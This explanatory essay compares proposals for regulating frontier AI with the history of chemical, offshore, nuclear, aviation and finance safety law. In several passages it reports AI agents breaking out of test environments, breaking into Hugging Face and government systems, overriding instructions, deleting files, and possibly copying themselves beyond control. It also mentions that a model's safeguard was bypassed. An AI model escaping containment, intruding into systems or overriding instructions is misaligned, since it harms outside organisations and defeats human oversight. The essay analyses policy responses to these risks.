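| OpenAI | Technical standards | Nobody named | Left open |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Medicines, food, finance, transport and energy | Regulators with statutory powers | Mainly release |

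The committee's plan is the closest to major-hazard law. Developers would have a statutory duty to prevent harm, and those with designated high-risk systems would have to provide evidence for their safety claims. According to SCL, a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a reassessment, much as a material change does on an oil platform. The committee lists ten gaps in British safeguards, and all except the release of a model that nobody can withdraw have some counterpart in chemical or offshore law.

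The first gap on the list, the lack of defined harms and acceptable risks, matters most for the new duty. No developer of a general-purpose model could prevent all harm, so Parliament would probably have to limit the duty to what is reasonably practicable, as it did in 1974. The committee wants ministers to use evidence from the AI Security Institute (AISI) to decide which risks society should accept, and the regulator to enforce those decisions.

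The British proposals differ on AISI's role. ControlAI would turn it into the regulator, and the legal news site Mondaq reports that OpenAI wants it to have a central role in any new regime. The committee would keep it separate from the regulator. Companies may tell AISI more if it cannot punish them, as with the Chemical Safety Board. But a separate regulator would have to recruit its own engineers from the same small group of people as AISI and the companies.

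ControlAI takes more from nuclear licensing. A developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a data centre would need one to operate above 10^17 operations a second. Some capabilities would be illegal at any size, and so would any system whose developer could not make a robust safety case for it. The data centre threshold seems far too low. A leading AI chip from 2023 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a room with 100 of them would need a licence, even though those chips would take about three years to do a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

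Amodei's June plan is modeled on aviation regulation. An outside tester would examine each model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of these dangers. This is a form of product certification, and it would have missed the agents that reached outsiders in 2026 while still in training or testing.

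The November version is closer to major-hazard law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that developers would also have to assess the risks when they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and that the authorities could stop either activity. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Amodei compares this wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own, while ControlAI would ban using models to improve their successors.

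Amodei would allow authorised private organisations to do the testing, but Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of delegating safety checks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Independent testers would have less reason to be lenient than a company's own employees, but the agency overseeing them would still need enough expertise to check their work.

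Hassabis bases his proposal on Finra, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Finra is effective because brokers must belong to it to deal with the public, and the voluntary stage has no such requirement. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, made a similar point in TechCentral, calling the outcome of voluntary compliance "only a suggestion, not a standard".

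OpenAI's standards would include common measurements and rules for reporting incidents, which would be useful in a law, but they don't specify who would enforce them. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that none of the industries it examined relied on companies to regulate themselves. It also looked at what their regulators cost. In 2022 Britain's nuclear regulator spent about £90 million and had 671 staff. By 2023 the government had committed a one-off £100 million over 18 months to its AI taskforce.

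### Accidents and the laws that followed

Safety engineers sometimes say that their rules are written in blood. The history of major-hazard law seems to support them:

- Flixborough, England, June 1974: an explosion at a chemical plant killed 28 people, and regulations of 1982 made British sites notify the authorities of large stocks of dangerous substances.
- Seveso, Italy, July 1976: a chemical plant released dioxin over nearby towns, and the first Seveso directive followed in June 1982.
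- Bhopal, India, December 1984: gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people, and the United States passed a law on chemical emergency planning and public information in October 1986.
- Piper Alpha, North Sea, July 1988: the platform's explosion killed 167 people, and Britain introduced offshore safety cases through regulations of 1992.

Aviation and finance also got new regulators after disasters. Congress created the FAA's predecessor in 1958, two years after a collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people, and Finra's predecessor dates from the reforms that followed the 1929 stock market crash.

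These laws took between two and eight years to arrive, far longer than a frontier model stays in the lead.

But such laws do not always follow deaths. The Seveso release killed nobody at the time, though it forced more than 700 people from their homes and led the authorities to slaughter tens of thousands of animals. The United States tightened its drug law in 1962 after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Americans largely escaped harm because an official, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug, so for American lawmakers the disaster was close to a near miss.

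The Robens report is a better exception. A committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, began reviewing British safety law in 1970 and reported in 1972. A bill based on its work was already before Parliament when the Flixborough plant exploded, and it became the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act two months later. No single disaster had prompted the review. However, about 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Britain, so Parliament was still responding to harm that had already occurred.

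Governments have also acted without a relevant accident. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required licences for private reactors before the country had a commercial nuclear power station, although the bombing of Hiroshima had already shown how destructive nuclear energy could be. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines on genetic engineering for the laboratories it funded. Biologists had asked for caution and suspended some of their own experiments because they feared accidents that had not yet happened.

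This is weak evidence about how often a disaster is necessary for legislation, because people remember laws linked to famous accidents and forget the accidents that changed nothing and the laws that came from routine committee work. It does suggest that governments can act early when experts agree on the danger or when the new rules cost little.

### What the near misses of 2026 have changed

Legislatures have already passed some AI laws without waiting for a disaster. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier AI laws before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Amodei describes the three state laws as transparency laws, and legislatures can agree on disclosure much more easily than on a power to stop training.

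Several calls for stronger law also came before July. In his June essay, Amodei says it is time to go beyond transparency, mainly because of what Claude Mythos Preview could do to computer security. A speaker in a House of Lords debate on 4 June, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), wanted Parliament to put its principles for AI into statute. The near misses came too late to prompt these proposals, but they provided better evidence for later ones. The Joint Committee on Human Rights used OpenAI's July incident to show that AI systems can override instructions, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites agents that broke out of test environments and entered government systems.

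The main American response was voluntary. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers auditing and board oversight. NDTV Profit reported that President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. In InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomes the accord but argues that the public would be at risk if even one company dropped its commitments.

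Mondaq reports that Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, the first time this had happened with a major model. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but AISI had no power to require it.

The British and US governments refused the strongest measures. British ministers rejected a "kill switch" that would let them turn off a model in an emergency, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, but it lacked government support and had little chance of becoming law. A senior White House adviser had said there would be no "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines.

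By the start of December, neither Congress nor Parliament had passed a frontier AI law in response to the near misses. It was too early to tell whether they had had an effect, because less than five months had passed since July, and even after Bhopal Congress took almost two years to pass a law. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January, which might help Amodei's proposals, although the president could still veto a bill.

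Britain's position was also changing. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI was near a "tipping point". IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and wants governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027. He spoke after a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department, which the government was treating as AI-enabled, though investigators had not established who was responsible. If they confirm that the attack used AI, ministers will be responding to actual harm as well as near misses.

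### The case for waiting

Amodei gives one of the best arguments against early legislation, which he himself accepted until recently. In 2023 and 2024, he thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it was unclear how to test for this or prevent it. A detailed law could have created pointless work and missed the real danger. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too widespread to control easily.

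California's experience supports him. Its legislature passed SB 53 in 2025, but the responsible state office said the law's definition of a reportable incident did not cover the Hugging Face attack a year after its passage. Still, California now has a law to amend and an office to receive reports. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that governments already regulate other technologies whose risks are uncertain. It warns against repeating the history of climate policy, in which governments treated the problem as a research question for decades.

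Early rules could also protect the companies that help to write them. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who predicts that a testing body would become "pure regulatory capture", serving the companies it regulates. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspects AI companies of "moat digging", or making it harder for smaller rivals to compete. In 2024, before the current proposals, a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of capture, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

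This objection is strongest against Hassabis's plan, because the developers would pay for the standards body and have representatives on its board. He would exempt start-ups, which protects competition but could let a small company release a dangerous model untested. Charging by company size would be better than exempting start-ups. If seven large developers shared the cost of a regulator the size of Britain's nuclear one, each would pay about £13 million a year, and a start-up could pay almost nothing.

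A regulator can also be captured unintentionally if it accepts documents that contain little information. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that a law could stop a determined company from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate safety policy that it treats as the real one.

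Delay is a more immediate problem. Sacks compares a testing body to the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and says that approval by aviation or medicines regulators takes years. Amodei himself complains that a typical drug takes seven or eight years to get through regulation. A new leading model appears about every seven weeks, so a model that spent even one year in review would be seven leading models behind by the time customers could use it. This is a strong argument for giving reviewers a legal deadline and enough staff to meet it.

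Sacks and Trump also argue that slowing American companies would let China catch up. To prevent this, Amodei proposes blocking exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that American developers have time to take more care. If the controls don't work or the American lead is too small, a long delay could let developers outside the regulator's reach build the most capable models, though a review of a few weeks would make much less difference.

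### Whether liability and competition are enough

Another view is that no new regulator is needed, because a company that must pay for the harm it causes will take care to prevent it. The company knows more about its model than any official does, and can choose the cheapest effective safeguard. Courts also rule after the harm has happened, so they don't have to predict what will go wrong.

Liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. Liability alone would give it a financial reason to spend about 1% of what the danger justifies spending on safety. A larger company would have more to lose, and compulsory insurance would help, but no insurer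 could cover the worst cases. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability alongside regulation, and Amodei would still allow lawsuits against companies that comply with the new rules.

Competition can sometimes improve safety. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about the Anthropic safety practices that attracted them, and says those companies often become more interested in the practices as a result. Customers may also avoid a model that deletes their files. But recruits and customers have little reason to reward a developer for protecting strangers, and the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 were mostly not customers choosing between models.

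### Powers before detailed rules

The main argument against waiting is that the first AI disaster might be too large to learn from. After Flixborough, Britain still had the engineers, courts and ministries it needed to write better rules. It might not have them after an engineered epidemic, or after a model had copied itself beyond anyone's control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His estimate is a personal judgement, not based on any accident record, but even a much smaller chance would make waiting to learn from the first disaster a poor plan.

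This argument shows convincingly that waiting is dangerous, but it gives little guidance on what the law should require. A poorly targeted rule would be no better at preventing an extreme accident than at preventing an ordinary one.

Delaying legislation does not prevent governments from intervening. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that weaker rival models could do the same things, but had to disable both models worldwide. It restored them two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or protocol. The United States therefore already has a way to stop a model, and the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that officials could use it against any company they found inconvenient.

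The 1974 Act suggests a way to legislate early without guessing every detail. Parliament created general duties, a regulator with the power to prohibit dangerous work, and a procedure for making more specific regulations. Rules on large stocks of chemicals followed eight years later under the same Act. An AI law could similarly begin with a general duty on developers, access for inspectors, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop training or release. The regulator would add technical rules as it learned which ones worked.

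A broad power to stop companies is easy to abuse, so the first law would need some detail. Limiting the power to Amodei's four dangers is a reasonable start, although the regulator should be able to add a fifth with the legislature's approval. A developer should receive written reasons for any order and be able to appeal to a court within days. The order should stay in force during the appeal, because a court could not undo the release of a model's weights.
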